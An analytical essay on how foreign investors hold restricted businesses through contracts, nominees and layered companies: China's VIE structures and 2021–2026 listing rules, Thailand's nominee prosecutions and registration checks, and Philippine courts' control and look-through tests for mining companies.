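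The effect of voiding a nominee contract depends on what the nominee can keep. If courts award the hidden investor most of the gain as compensation, the nominee has less reason to break the agreement. Zuo and Xin, in *Splitting gains and losses in void nominee shareholding*, report continuing debate over who owns the shares and how to divide the gains. Huld explains in *Company Law Draft Judicial Interpretation Part III* that the Supreme People's Court published a draft interpretation covering invalid nominee arrangements in September 2025.

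### A definition of control, drafted and dropped

In January 2015 the Ministry of Commerce published a draft foreign investment law. Article 15 would have treated foreigners who controlled a Chinese company through contracts or trusts as foreign investors in it. According to China Justice Observer, a website on Chinese law, Article 18 defined control to include any agreement giving decisive influence over a company's business, finances, staff or technology. Almost every VIE would have met that definition. Foreigners who used such contracts in sectors closed to foreign investment could have gone to prison.

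The ministry also proposed letting the government treat a company's VIE as Chinese if Chinese nationals actually controlled the company. Wang Shuo, a Shanghai lawyer interviewed by CKGSB, a business school in Beijing, thought this would clearly allow existing VIEs under Chinese control to continue operating in restricted industries. The draft left open what would happen to VIEs that foreigners actually controlled. GlobalCapital's *China crackdown prompts rethink on VIE structures* pointed out that Chinese investment law had never mentioned the structure before.

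The next draft, in December 2018, left VIEs out, and so did the law that the legislature passed in March 2019. Oxford Law Blogs (2022) describes the omission as a continuation of "strategic ambiguity". The law defines foreign investment as direct or indirect investment, including the acquisition of shares, property or "other similar interests" in a Chinese company, and any other form that laws or the State Council may prescribe. Contractual control could fit several of these phrases. The State Council could therefore bring VIEs within the law without going back to the legislature.

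Regulators may have kept using the discarded test from the 2015 draft. In October 2020 the scooter maker Ninebot became the first company with a VIE to list in mainland China, on Shanghai's technology board. It held a telecoms licence that limits foreign ownership to 50%. Its two Chinese founders owned 25.79% of the shares but had 63.47% of the votes, because their shares carried extra votes. Approval took 18 months, although the board's rules set a maximum of six. The founders' votes would have mattered a great deal under the 2015 draft, but no official said they had decided the matter.

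### Founders on both sides of the contract

In a company like Ninebot, the founder can keep control through the VIE, so it is mostly wrong to describe the structure, as many accounts do, as a way for foreigners to control a Chinese company that the law closes to them. The founder may be the registered owner of the licence holder and also have a majority of votes in the Cayman parent. The proxy gives the licence holder's votes to a subsidiary of the Cayman company. The Cayman board decides who runs the subsidiary, and the founder decides who sits on the board, so the founder still controls the votes given up by proxy. Foreign shareholders can gain from the company's growth, but they cannot outvote the founder at any point in this chain.

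The ride-hailing company Didi was an extreme case. After it listed in New York in 2021, its founders owned 9.9% of the shares but had 57.3% of the votes, enough to outvote all the other shareholders combined.

Even the right to income can be weaker than it looks, because Chinese companies with VIEs have often kept their profits in China, where reinvested money enjoys tax advantages. Foreign shareholders have therefore depended on a rising share price. Yahoo did very well this way, despite losing the argument over Alipay. It paid $1 billion for its stake in Alibaba in 2005. When Alibaba listed in 2014, Yahoo sold 4.9% of the company for about $8 billion and still held shares worth over $27 billion.

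Foreigners did control some VIEs. GigaMedia, an outside company, ran a Chinese games business until it lost the seals. In 2012 Walmart sought a majority of Yihaodian, an online retailer that operated its platform for other sellers through a VIE. The Ministry of Commerce let Walmart buy the shares but forbade it to run that platform through a VIE. The official reason was competition, and Han Kun stresses that the ministry drew no conclusion about whether VIEs are legal. Still, the authorities seem to have been harder on arrangements that put a foreign operator in charge than on those that left a Chinese founder in charge. Chinachem does not fit this pattern, since it had only 6.5% of the bank and one board seat, but the rules at the time barred any foreign holding in a bank.

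A VIE controlled by its founder, as at Alibaba, can satisfy a foreign-ownership cap meant to keep Chinese people in charge, but it defeats a cap meant to keep the gains in China. The structure also gives the government some leverage, because a company whose licence depends on official tolerance has good reason to cooperate. Chinese companies with VIEs have employed more surplus staff and donated more after natural disasters than comparable companies without them, possibly because of that pressure. Founders also benefited, as when a rule against foreign owners gave Ma his reason for moving Alipay out of Alibaba, whose largest shareholders had no good way to reverse the move.

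### New rules for listing abroad

Didi went ahead with its listing despite officials' concerns about the security of its data, and raised $4.4 billion. Within days the government announced an investigation and had app stores remove Didi's apps. According to Fortune's *Beijing overhauls rules on companies seeking an overseas IPO* (2021), overseas listings had until then gone "virtually unchecked for two decades".

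In December 2021 the planning and commerce authorities revised the negative list, which sets out the sectors where foreign investment is banned or limited. From January 2022, a Chinese company in a banned sector needed its regulator's consent to list abroad. Foreign investors could take no part in running the company and could hold at most 10% of it each and 30% together. The authorities said the requirements would not affect foreign ownership of companies that had already listed.

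Stinebower (2022), in *China's 2021 Negative List Increases Risks of VIE Investment*, called this a blow to VIEs, because the contracts exist to give an offshore company a say in management. The wording does not clearly cover VIEs, since it applies to domestic companies listing abroad, and the company that lists in a VIE group is usually registered in the Cayman Islands. To apply it to VIEs, Stinebower relied on separate draft rules on overseas listings, which treated the typical VIE listing as an indirect listing of the Chinese business.

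Ren and Feng, in *China's new VIE rule eases concerns about overseas IPOs*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the securities regulator's draft of the same week. The draft let companies with VIEs list abroad if they met compliance rules, which Ren and Feng described as tacit approval. The documents are consistent if regulators were willing to accept foreign money as long as foreigners did not run the business. A founder with most of the votes could meet that condition, although the contracts still formally give control to a foreign-owned subsidiary.

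In February 2023, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) issued final rules requiring Chinese groups to file with it and wait before listing a Cayman company in New York or Hong Kong. They could previously list one without the CSRC's approval. The rules cover all red-chip companies, with or without VIEs. In April 2026, the commission punished a company for breaching the rules for the first time, according to *CSRC reaffirms US listing access, issues first penalty for offshore filing* (Zhou, 2026).

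The drafts of these rules defined control much as the abandoned 2015 law had. Anyone who could materially influence a company's operations, finances, staff or technology through contracts would have counted as controlling it. Chinese officials were thus prepared to treat control by contract as control when deciding whether a listing needed their approval, but they left open whether the same contracts broke the limits on foreign ownership.

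### Is the ambiguity deliberate?

Huang, Yi and Li argue that China keeps the legality of VIEs unclear to balance national security against the benefits of overseas listings, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang, Yi & Li on the Legality of the VIE Structure* (2026). A clear ban would have cut off foreign capital for the country's most successful internet companies. Clear approval would have let foreign investors get around the negative list by using a VIE. Leaving the question open allowed the state to accept foreign investment while keeping the power to block any it did not want.

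Some of the history supports them. Before Sina's listing in 2000, the ministry that regulated its business unofficially reassured the company. In an earlier example from telecoms, the state-owned operator China Unicom brought foreign money into a closed sector from 1995 by putting a joint venture between the investors and the network. The government declared these arrangements invalid in 1998, after Unicom had raised what it needed. The 2015 draft also shows that officials knew how to write a clear rule on contractual control, so the gap in the 2019 law was not an oversight.

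But the same paper gives less flattering reasons for the ambiguity, including rivalry between agencies and officials who profit from discretion. The games circular looks like a product of such rivalry. The Ministry of Culture, which had the main responsibility for online games, did not sign it, and neither did the commerce and telecoms ministries. If ministries disagree and none can overrule the others, the result is hard for outsiders to tell from a policy of silence, and both explanations may be true.

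Huang, Yi and Li also say that investors face less uncertainty than critics claim, and reject the view that the VIE market has no law or legal protection. The critics are concerned with the case where the state turns against a VIE, in which investors could do little. A Chinese court could find the contracts invalid on the ground used in Chinachem. China's investment treaties usually protect only investments that comply with Chinese law, so an international tribunal might well refuse to hear the claim. The discount on companies with VIEs also suggests that many investors take the danger seriously.

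The risk differs between companies, so both sides are partly right. An order against all VIEs would hit Alibaba, Tencent and hundreds of billions of dollars of investors' money, and do China a good deal of harm. No government body has issued such an order in more than twenty years, and the 2021 rules spared existing listings. Huang, Yi and Li are probably right about that risk. A small company whose local manager holds the seals, or whose sector suddenly attracts a regulator's attention, has much less protection, and most losses have come from cases like these.

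### The tightening of 2026

Bloomberg Law's *China Clamps Down on Key Route to Hong Kong IPOs After Boom* (March 2026) reported that regulators were discouraging red-chip companies from listing in Hong Kong and had asked some to change their structure first. The CSRC was milder in public, saying that some red-chip companies had "relatively low ownership transparency and higher compliance risks" and, as Macau Daily Times reported, that it had told only a "small number" to dismantle their structures.

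The scrutiny went well beyond VIEs. The red-chip companies waiting for approval that month included a hotpot chain, a grocery chain and a cosmetics brand, according to ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes*. Such businesses can usually be held through shares, so they are unlikely to need contracts to get round an ownership cap. Advisers quoted in the article suggested other motives, including slowing the flow of capital out of China and discouraging American funds from investing in strategic technology. Tian Meng, a lawyer quoted in Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny*, said that people had always accused red-chip structures of dodging mainland rules and helping capital flight.

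Companies with VIEs faced a harder choice. In April, Caixin's *China’s Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms’ IPO Paths* (2026) reported that two AI start-ups, StepFun and Moonshot AI, were weighing whether to keep their VIEs or dismantle them at considerable cost. Caixin estimated that dismantling a VIE can delay a listing by six to 12 months. By June, more companies were dismantling their red-chip structures, according to Li's *China red-chip crackdown forces IPO hopefuls to rethink offshore listings* (2026).

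That month the CSRC still approved a Hong Kong listing by Momenta, a self-driving company with a Cayman parent. Qi (2026), in *Momenta granted regulatory approval to list in Hong Kong amid rumoured crackdown*, noted that it was the first approval for a company with a similar structure in over four months.

In November the commission went further and told law firms that red-chip companies founded after the 2023 rules must move their registration to China before they can list abroad, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026). Most of those that had applied without doing so had failed to convince the regulator that they needed an offshore parent. By then it had approved only six red-chip listings in Hong Kong in 2026. Reuters gives two conflicting figures for 2025. One is 50 and the other implies between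 14 and 26, but even 14 would be more than twice the 2026 number.

Once the registration moves and the Cayman parent is gone, a foreign investor who buys the company's shares in Hong Kong owns part of the Chinese company itself. This makes little difference in a sector without an ownership cap, such as hotpot restaurants. In a capped sector, foreign shareholders now count towards the cap, and funds that invested through the Cayman company must exchange their holdings for shares within the limit or sell. The new requirement could therefore have the same effect on young companies that the 2015 draft would have had on all companies, without anyone deciding whether VIE contracts are legal.

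*北京收紧红筹企业境外上市监管* (2026), an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that some Chinese companies that had planned to list in Singapore through an offshore parent are turning to listing the mainland company directly. One law firm said it was already preparing several such listings. The CSRC gave its guidance to lawyers confidentially and did not publish it as a rule, so the legal status of older VIEs is as unclear as before. Huang, Yi and Li predicted in October that this ambiguity would continue, and so far it has, though it is now much less useful to companies founded after 2023.

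## Thai shareholders standing in for foreign owners

Unlike China with its VIEs, Thailand has banned nominee shareholders outright since 1972, but foreign investors have used them anyway. A 2006 US Embassy Bangkok cable, *Foreign Investors Leery As Shin Investigation Widens*, cites a Thai think tank's estimate that nominees held 24.1% of the shares in all companies on the country's stock exchange, worth about $26 billion.

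### How Thai law counts foreign ownership

Thailand's *Foreign Business Act* (1999) sorts restricted businesses into three lists. List One, which includes land trading and rice farming, is closed to foreigners. Foreigners need permission to enter businesses on the other two lists. List Two covers national security and Thai culture, and List Three covers sectors where the government thinks Thais cannot yet compete, such as small shops and brokerage. A company counts as foreign if foreigners hold at least half its shares or provide at least half its capital. If both foreign stakes are below half, the company counts as Thai and may enter any of these businesses without permission.

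Under the 1972 decree that the Act replaced, a company's nationality also depended on how many of its shareholders were foreigners. The Act dropped this headcount but kept the test of shares and capital. Saypan (2020) points out in *Legal Problems Concerning Nominee Arrangements in Relation to Foreign Business* that neither law took account of votes. Thai company law lets founders attach almost any rights to preference shares.

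Suppose a company issues 100 shares at the same price. Thai investors buy 51 preference shares that carry one vote for every ten shares, and a foreign investor buys 49 ordinary shares that carry one vote each. The foreigner has 49 of the 54.1 votes, or about 91%. The company still counts as Thai because the foreigner provided only 49% of the capital. Northgate needed a proxy to get the votes at Quay Storage, but here the terms of the shares give the foreigner control without a side agreement. The Council of State, which advises the Thai government on law, has accepted such shares as valid in company law because it regards voting rights as a private matter between shareholders.

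Section 36 of the Act makes it a crime for a Thai person or company to hold shares as a foreigner's nominee so that the foreigner can get round the Act. In Siam Legal's translation, it also covers Thais who help a foreigner run a restricted business without permission, and those who present a joint business as entirely their own. The penalty is up to three years in prison, a fine of 100,000 to 1 million baht (about $3,000 to $29,000), or both. A court can also close the business.

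The Act does not define a nominee, however, so a prosecutor has to show why a Thai shareholder bought the shares. A retired dentist who puts her savings into preference shares with a fixed dividend and few votes is an ordinary investor. A driver who holds identical shares bought with a foreigner's money is probably a nominee, even though the share register would look the same.

For decades, according to the embassy cable, the Commerce Ministry judged a company's nationality by its registered shareholdings and ignored who controlled it. When people challenged nominee structures, the government amended the rules to confirm this approach. Small law firms acted as majority partner in hundreds of businesses at once. The cable calls this "very Thai", because politicians could keep a popular restriction on foreigners while the economy still got foreign money. Huang, Yi and Li give a similar account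 of China's ambiguity, but the Thai statute was clear enough and officials chose not to enforce it.

### Temasek's purchase of Shin Corporation

In January 2006 the family of Thailand's prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, sold its 49.6% of Shin Corporation, a holding company whose main asset was a large stake in the country's leading mobile operator. A group led by Temasek, the Singapore government's investment company, paid 73.3 billion baht (about $1.9 billion) for the shares. A new law had just raised the cap on foreign ownership of telecoms companies from 25% to 49%.

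Two Thai-registered companies, Aspen and Cedar, bought the shares. Temasek announced that Shin would remain "a majority Thai-owned company". That depended on a third company, Kularb Kaew, one of Cedar's shareholders.

| Company | Temasek's share of the capital | Other holders | Nationality by share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspen | 100% | None | Foreign |
| Cedar | 49% | Kularb Kaew about 41%, Siam Commercial Bank about 10% | Thai |
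| Kularb Kaew | 49%, with 90% of the votes | A small group of Thai investors, 51% | Thai |

Stock market rules obliged the buyers to make an offer for the rest of Shin, and most of the other shareholders accepted. By October, as Bangkok Post's *Thailand launches criminal investigation into Temasek-Shin deal* (2006) reported, Aspen held 42% of Shin and Cedar 54.5%. Shin counted as Thai because Cedar held most of it, and Cedar counted as Thai because Kularb Kaew and the bank held 51% of it. If Kularb Kaew was really foreign, about 90% of Cedar was foreign as well, and so was nearly all of Shin. (The Philippines sometimes multiplies stakes through such layers, as the next section explains. If Temasek still held 49% of Cedar in October, that method would have given it at least 69% of Shin.)

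Temasek held its shares in Kularb Kaew through a unit called Cypress, which had 49% of the capital but 90% of the votes. Preference shares with one vote for every ten, as in the example above, would produce almost exactly this result. Cypress's votes let Temasek direct how Kularb Kaew used its 41% of Cedar. Together with its own 49%, Temasek controlled about 90% of Cedar, and through Cedar and Aspen it controlled more than 96% of Shin. The embassy cable reports that the Thai partners' dividends were limited too, so they had neither control nor much of the profit.

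In March Surin Uptakoon, a Thai businessman based in Malaysia, took 68% of Kularb Kaew, which made the company look much more Thai-owned. If his shares had carried only one vote for every ten shares, he would have had less than a fifth of the votes despite holding 68% of the capital.

Bangkok Post articles collected in Samui For Sale's *Shin Corp Deal* describe a leaked report by the ministry's Department of Business Development, which said that two of the Thai investors, Pong Sarasin and Suphadej Poonpipat, had bought their shares with loans from Siam Commercial Bank and that Cypress had guaranteed the loans. This arrangement is harder to spot than Sabo's direct loan from Northgate, because the lender was a respectable Thai bank and Temasek's part appeared only in the guarantee. But under a guarantee the foreign company pays if the borrower does not, so the two men may have had little of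 their own money at risk.

At the end of August 2006 the department formally found that Kularb Kaew had broken section 36 and passed the case to the police. A senior official said the evidence showed money coming from abroad for Thai shareholders to buy Shin shares. Temasek replied that it had complied with all laws, held only one seat on Shin's board and had no intention of interfering in its management. This does little to show that Temasek lacked control of Shin, because a shareholder with nearly all the votes can replace the board whenever it wants. The Thai definition, however, still depended on who had provided the capital.

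The army overthrew Thaksin in September. The commerce ministry's permanent secretary said the investigation would continue, but the new minister, Krirk-krai Jirapaet, raised the possibility of an amnesty for the estimated 13,000 companies with nominees. He also asked why Thailand should not let foreigners own 51% of companies in sectors where it could not compete and wanted their help.

The police never acted on the file, according to *Mystery deal gets even murkier* (2013), an opinion column in The Nation. Temasek had sold some of its shares by then but still held about 52% of Shin. The column put Temasek's dividends, capital gains and other benefits since 2006 at more than 225 billion baht. The buyers of the shares Temasek sold used depositary receipts, which a subsidiary of the stock exchange issues and which pay dividends but carry no votes. Foreigners can therefore lawfully collect profits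 from a company with a foreign ownership cap if they give up control, which would not help an investor who wants to run the business.

An opposition politician told the embassy that the Shin deal was too blatant to overlook, but implied that his party had no interest in investigating other businesses. Thousands of companies with similar arrangements continued to operate.

### The contractor of the State Audit Office tower

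On 28 March 2025 an earthquake in Myanmar brought down an unfinished tower in Bangkok, killing at least 92 people. No other building in Thailand collapsed completely. The tower was to house the State Audit Office, and one of its two contractors was China Railway No. 10 (Thailand), part of a Chinese state-owned group.

The China Railway No 10 company was set up in August 2018 and had capital of 100 million baht, according to Khaosod English's *China Railway’s Exec Bailed, Xin Ke Yuan Defends Quality* (2025). Chinese shareholders held 49% and three Thais held 51%, which would have cost the Thais 51 million baht, or about $1.5 million. Thai PBS World's *China Railways No 10 company director formally booked by DSI* reported that investigators did not believe the Thais had paid, given their finances. A Bangkok Post article carried by Magzter (2025) reported that more than ten companies shared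 the same group of Thai directors and the same registered address.

None of this was hard to find, since the shareholders' names had been in a public registry for more than six years. During that time, the company helped win a 2.1 billion baht contract to build the headquarters of the government's auditors.

Prosecutors charged the company and four people in June 2025, and the Criminal Court gave its verdict on 18 November 2026. According to ABC News' *A Chinese executive is convicted* (2026), the court found that the company and its director, Zhang Chuanling, had used Thai nominees to hide foreign ownership and had run a construction business without permission. The court fined each of them 1 million baht, sentenced Zhang to three years in prison and ordered the company to stop operating. The judgment can still be appealed.

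The court also convicted the three Thai shareholders. It sentenced two to six years and the third to three, then reduced each sentence by a fifth because they had confessed. Six years is twice the Act's maximum for one offence, so the two were presumably guilty of more than one. Even after the reduction, those two face nearly two years more than the foreign director whose company they held shares in.

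The confessions probably made a difference, because a prosecutor in a nominee case has to prove intention, which the nominee knows as well as anyone. In the Shin case, none of the Thai investors is known to have confessed, and they included prominent businessmen with plausible reasons to buy shares.

The 1 million baht fine is less than 0.05% of the tower contract. The order to close the company is a heavier penalty, but according to the broadcaster Thai PBS (2026), it takes effect only when the other cases, which concern the building's collapse, are over. The nominee verdict establishes who owned the contractor, but does not address whether its ownership affected how it built the tower.

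### What the checks of 2026 can detect

In February 2026 the Department of Business Development counted 121,096 companies with both Thai and foreign shareholders, according to TCIJ's *Thailand to Inspect 12 Provinces Over Suspected Nominee Companies* (2026). Foreigners held less than half of about 97% of these companies, as the law requires, so this group includes both honest joint ventures and nominee companies. A government spokesperson later said that the department used such figures for screening and that they did not imply wrongdoing.

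Most of the new measures concern the source of the Thai shareholders' money. Since 1 January, Thai shareholders in certain new companies have had to submit three months of bank statements showing a payment that matches the price and date of their share purchase. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-Up* says the rule applies when foreigners hold a minority of the shares, or when Thais own all the shares but a foreigner is an authorised director, meaning one who can sign for the company.

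Officials can use the statements to spot a shareholder who never had the money. They can also catch a loan like Sabo's if Northgate sends the money shortly before she pays for the shares, because her statement would show the 510 arriving. They would probably miss it if Northgate had sent the money four months earlier. A loan from a local bank would appear on the statement, but a foreign company's guarantee of that loan might not, so the Kularb Kaew investors could well have passed this check.

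Thailand introduced a similar rule in August 2006, but unlike the 2026 rule, it applied only when foreigners held more than 40% of a new company. In those cases the ministry asked for six months of bank statements. The embassy reported that within weeks one law firm had registered two companies with 39% foreign ownership, and that officials had approved both without further scrutiny.

The embassy also noticed in 2006 that an investor could register a company with genuine Thai shareholders and bring in foreign money later. Twenty years on, the department said applicants were doing much the same thing, and it responded with two orders. The order that took effect on 1 April applies when a company whose authorised directors are all Thai wants to let a foreigner sign on its behalf. Baker McKenzie lists what the Thai directors must confirm in a signed letter:

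- all the shareholders have genuinely invested and paid for their shares;
- no Thai is taking part in the business as a nominee;
- they understand that giving officials false information is a crime;
- officials may pass the letter on to law enforcement.

A director who is willing to lie can sign this letter, so it cannot reveal a nominee by itself. It is probably more useful in a later prosecution, because the director can hardly claim not to have thought about the question, and it may be easier to prove that a statement about payment was false than to prove why someone bought shares. Some directors may also refuse to sign, especially employees or accountants who could lose their licence.

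The order in force since 1 August extends the bank checks to later changes of shareholders, directors and signatories. TCIJ's *Thailand Tightens Business Registration Rules to Crack Down on Foreign Nominee Companies* (2026) reports that officials now ask for bank statements from both the Thai investor who paid and whoever received the money. Officials can therefore see whether the payment arrived and whether the recipient sent it straight back to a foreigner, as long as this happened within the three months. The department eventually wants to check the data directly with banks, which would make forged statements useless.

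It has also searched the registry for people who own shares in too many companies. The Nation (2026) reported in June that 29 accounting offices and 140 bookkeepers in eight provinces popular with foreigners held shares in 2,040 companies with foreign co-investors. The shares were worth about 2.5 billion baht, or an average of 15 million per holder. The bookkeepers were probably lending their names, though some may be rich enough to have bought the shares themselves. Such a search works well against professional nominees, but it would miss a foreigner's wife or business partner who holds shares in a single company.

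None of these checks covers voting rights. A Thai investor who pays 51 million baht from savings for preference shares with one vote in ten would pass all of them, and so would a company that pays most of its profit to a foreign partner in service fees. In April the department held public hearings on an amendment to the Act that would cover such cases. Schlüter and Chrometzka (2026) explain in *New measures targeting nominee arrangements* that the amendment would add a test of "actual control" to the 50% threshold. A company could then count as foreign if its governance, management or financing showed that foreigners made the decisions. Saypan had recommended a similar change six years earlier.

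Under that test the ministry could have classed Kularb Kaew as foreign because Temasek had 90% of the votes, without proving why anyone had bought shares. But many honest joint ventures give the foreign partner the final say over technology or budgets, and some of them could become foreign companies as soon as the test took effect. After the hearings the authorities still had to decide whether to draft an amendment or issue ministerial regulations.

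The government has also removed some of the reasons for using a nominee. In September it dropped the approval requirement for seven kinds of foreign service business, according to The Nation's *Thailand relaxes foreign business rules for seven service sectors* (2026). A foreign company that can lawfully own all of a business does not need to pay a Thai shareholder to hold 51%.

### Fewer nominees or better disguises

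Officials say the checks are working. The Nation (2026) reported in April that the department had found 1,373 high-risk companies in the first quarter, down from 3,511 a year earlier. From 1 to 23 April it found 175, down 73% from 658 in the same period of 2025. The department first said the first-quarter fall was 60% but later gave it as 51%, and it put the fall for April and May together at 65%. *Weekly Insight #47* (Rattanarojmongkol, 2026) reports a fall of 77%, to 643, for August to October.

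At least some of the fall is very likely real. Even the lower figures are large, and they came soon after rules that made the simplest kind of nominee harder to use. Under those rules, a bookkeeper who used to lend their name to a new company every month now needs a bank statement each time.

But the department counts new companies that look risky to it, whether or not foreigners secretly control them, and its figures exclude nominee companies that registered years ago. The number of companies in which foreigners hold less than half the shares rose from 118,016 in May to 119,116 in August. Many of these companies are honest, but the increase doesn't suggest that owners have been closing older nominee companies in large numbers.

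Some investors may have applied for a licence instead of using a nominee, which would be the best outcome for the government. Rattanarojmongkol reports 971 approvals under the Act from January to September, 26% more than a year earlier. But those roughly 200 extra licences can explain only a small part of the fall in the number of risky companies, which was around 2,000 in the first three months alone. Other investors may have stayed away, including some honest ones who did not want to hand over their partners' bank statements.

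The rest may have found a better way to hide foreign control. The January rule applies only if a foreigner appears as a shareholder or an authorised director, so it would not cover a foreigner who is neither but controls a wholly Thai-owned company through loans and contracts. That arrangement would be closer to a Chinese VIE than to the traditional Thai nominee company. It is also riskier for the foreigner, who would have no registered stake if the Thai owner stopped cooperating, so it may appeal mainly to investors who trust their partner or have leverage over them.

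The department itself has found another possible route. In June it was investigating two foreigners who had obtained Thai nationality and then registered companies in which they held more than half the shares and foreigners held the rest. By November it had screened 12,421 naturalised citizens with positions in 16,504 companies and marked 1,932 of those companies as high-risk. The Act gives officials no reason to treat a naturalised citizen who invests her own money differently from any other Thai shareholder. If she holds shares for others, she is a nominee, but her Thai nationality makes this harder to detect.

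The evidence fits a mixture of both explanations. The checks have probably stopped some cheap, careless nominee arrangements, but how much nominee control exists overall is unknown. The department could learn more by taking a random sample of companies it considers low-risk and tracing who paid for the shares and who gives the orders. If it found few nominees there, the fall in risky registrations would be much better evidence that the checks are working.

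Fear of prison is unlikely to explain much of the fall so far. In the year to October, the department referred 62,467 companies and other entities to 12 agencies, including 2,236 to the Department of Special Investigation, which had built the China Railway case. Rattanarojmongkol observes that the authorities find suspects quickly but take a long time to punish them, and that the November convictions came from a case that the building's collapse had already prompted.

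Malaysia ordered its own crackdown on illegal foreign-run businesses on 8 June 2026 (Yusof, 2026, *Malaysia tackles illegal foreign-owned firms, as regional crackdown widens*). Taiwan, where Chinese companies need a permit to operate, has opened 166 investigations since 2020 and secured at least 36 convictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership*. The companies often hid their Chinese owners behind shell companies in other countries or hired non-Chinese nationals to set up the business.

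## Layered companies in Philippine mining: two ways to count foreign ownership

Temasek held part of its stake in Shin through Kularb Kaew, a company that counted as Thai because Thais held 51% of its shares. In similar mining and telecommunications cases, Philippine courts have had to decide how much of a company foreigners own when they invest through another company.

The Philippine constitution of 1987 reserves certain mining agreements with the state for citizens and for companies whose capital is at least 60% Filipino-owned. The constitutions of 1935 and 1973 set the same percentage for natural resources, and the current one also applies it to public utilities. Foreign companies may take part in large-scale mining only under a separate kind of contract that the president signs.

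Filipinos call a nominee a dummy, and the Anti-Dummy Law of 1936 punishes citizens who lend their name or citizenship to evade a citizenship requirement. It also restricts foreigners in management posts. Under the Foreign Investments Act of 1991, if a company and its foreign shareholders both hold shares in a second company, at least 60% of the directors of each company must be Filipino.

### One mining company, counted twice

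In December 2006, Redmont, a Philippine mining company, wanted to explore parts of Palawan province and found that three other companies had already applied for the same areas. Redmont asked a government panel to reject them, arguing that a Canadian company, MBMI Resources, owned at least 60% of each.

One of the three was McArthur Mining. The Supreme Court's majority opinion in *Narra Nickel Mining v. Redmont Consolidated Mines Corp* (Velasco, 2014) listed the shareholders of McArthur and of its largest shareholder, Madridejos Mining.

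| Shareholder | Shares in McArthur | Shares in Madridejos |
|---|---|---|
| Madridejos Mining | 5,997 | – |
| Olympic Mines (Filipino) | – | 6,663 |
| MBMI Resources (Canadian) | 3,998 | 3,331 |
| Individual Filipinos, one share each | 3 | 4 |
| An American and a Canadian, one share each | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the control test, a shareholder company that is at least 60% Filipino counts as wholly Filipino. Filipinos held 6,667 of the 10,000 shares in Madridejos, or 66.67%, so all 5,997 of its shares in McArthur counted as Filipino. Three individual Filipinos held one share each, which brought the total to 6,000 shares, or exactly 60%, so McArthur would have failed the test if one of the three had been a foreigner.

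The look-through rule, which Philippine lawyers call the grandfather rule, counts only the Filipino part of Madridejos as Filipino. The foreign share of a company is

direct foreign holding + the sum, over each intermediate company, of (its stake × the foreign share in it).

Foreigners held 4,000 of McArthur's shares directly, or 40%. They also held 3,333 of the shares in Madridejos, or 33.33%, and Madridejos held 59.97% of McArthur. So the foreign share of McArthur was

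40% + (59.97% × 33.33%) = 40% + 19.99% = 59.99%.

A company that was 60% Filipino by the first count was 60% foreign by the second. In April 2014 the court used the second count and ruled, four to one, that McArthur and the other two applicants were foreign.

The gap between the two counts grows with each added layer. If foreigners own the full 40% allowed in a company and 40% of the company that owns the rest, their look-through share is 64%. Adding another layer with the same split raises it to 78.4%, and the company at the bottom still passes the control test.

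### Who paid for the shares

In 1967 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the corporate regulator, issued rules that contained both counts. They used the proportional count only when a shareholder company was less than 60% Filipino, and Madridejos met that threshold. In 2005 the Department of Justice wrote that the proportional count applied only when the 60–40 split was "in doubt", and the case depended largely on what those words meant.

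The mining companies said there could be doubt only if the Filipino share on paper was below 60%. Velasco replied that nobody trying to evade the rule would write 59% in a company's founding papers, because officials would reject the application. Justice Marvic Leonen, who dissented, pointed out that the department had followed "in doubt" with "i.e." and a description of companies below 60%. He wrote that "i.e." introduces a definition and that the department would have used "e.g." for an example. Leonen is right about what "i.e." means, but on his reading of the opinion, the stricter count would never apply to a company that had made sure to show 60% on paper.

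The main reason for doubt was who had paid for the shares. Olympic had paid nothing for its 6,663 shares in Madridejos, and MBMI had supplied 99.79% of the cash that Madridejos received for its shares. Madridejos then paid 825,000 pesos for its majority stake in McArthur, while MBMI paid 1.88 million pesos for its minority stake. Tracing the money through Madridejos, as the court traced the shares, shows that MBMI provided about 99.75% of the money McArthur's shareholders had paid in.

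Velasco called it "quite absurd" that the largest shareholder of Madridejos had paid nothing, but this may be less strange than it looks. In the Philippines, shares normally carry votes once the holder has promised to pay for them, and the rules on foreign ownership count such shares. Olympic may also have regarded its nickel properties, which the venture was to develop, as its contribution. But if so, it had contributed the land and left nearly all the financing to MBMI, which fits Redmont's account at least as well.

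MBMI's own papers were more damaging. It told its investors that it held 60% of a joint venture with Olympic and could earn up to 100%, subject to a 2.5% royalty. Its accounts put its interest in the other two applicants, Tesoro and Narra Nickel, at 60.0% and 60.4%, almost exactly the figures produced by the look-through count that its Philippine companies were asking the court to reject. Both sets of figures concerned ownership, whereas Alibaba's two descriptions of its licence holders addressed different questions.

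Leonen thought the joint venture was irrelevant because it was separate from the companies and owned no shares in McArthur or Tesoro. His point is fair for McArthur, which the quoted accounts do not name. But the accounts do list Tesoro, whose share register was identical to McArthur's except for the name of the majority shareholder.

Five months after Redmont's challenge, the companies applied to switch to the kind of contract that foreigners may hold. The president signed one in 2010, and the president's office cancelled it a year later. MBMI then said it had sold its interests to a Filipino company, DMCI. The court treated both the application and the reported sale as attempts to end the case before it could rule.

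Much of Leonen's dissent concerned procedure. He argued that a panel of mining arbitrators had no power to decide a company's nationality, and that Redmont had improperly taken the same complaint to four bodies. On the substance, he conceded that a closer look at who really owned the companies "could yield an entirely different conclusion". He found that the companies met the Filipino ownership minimum on paper and that Redmont had lost the right to have anyone look further, but he did not find that Filipinos controlled the companies.

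The regulator's enforcement department had applied the control test in 2009 and cleared the companies. Their applications might well have been approved if Redmont, which wanted the same land, had not challenged them. In the Chinese cases, nominee arrangements usually reached court after the parties fell out, but a competitor can also bring one to court, and has a reason to look for weaknesses the parties would rather hide.

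### Why neither count works alone

The best argument for the control test is that it tracks voting power. Suppose Filipinos own 60% of company B, and B owns 60% of company C. Leonen reasoned that the Filipinos can outvote the foreigners in B, and B can outvote the foreigners in C. Foreigners own 64% of C by the look-through count, but they cannot win an ordinary vote in either company. If the constitution is meant to keep Filipinos in control, the control test gives the right answer here.

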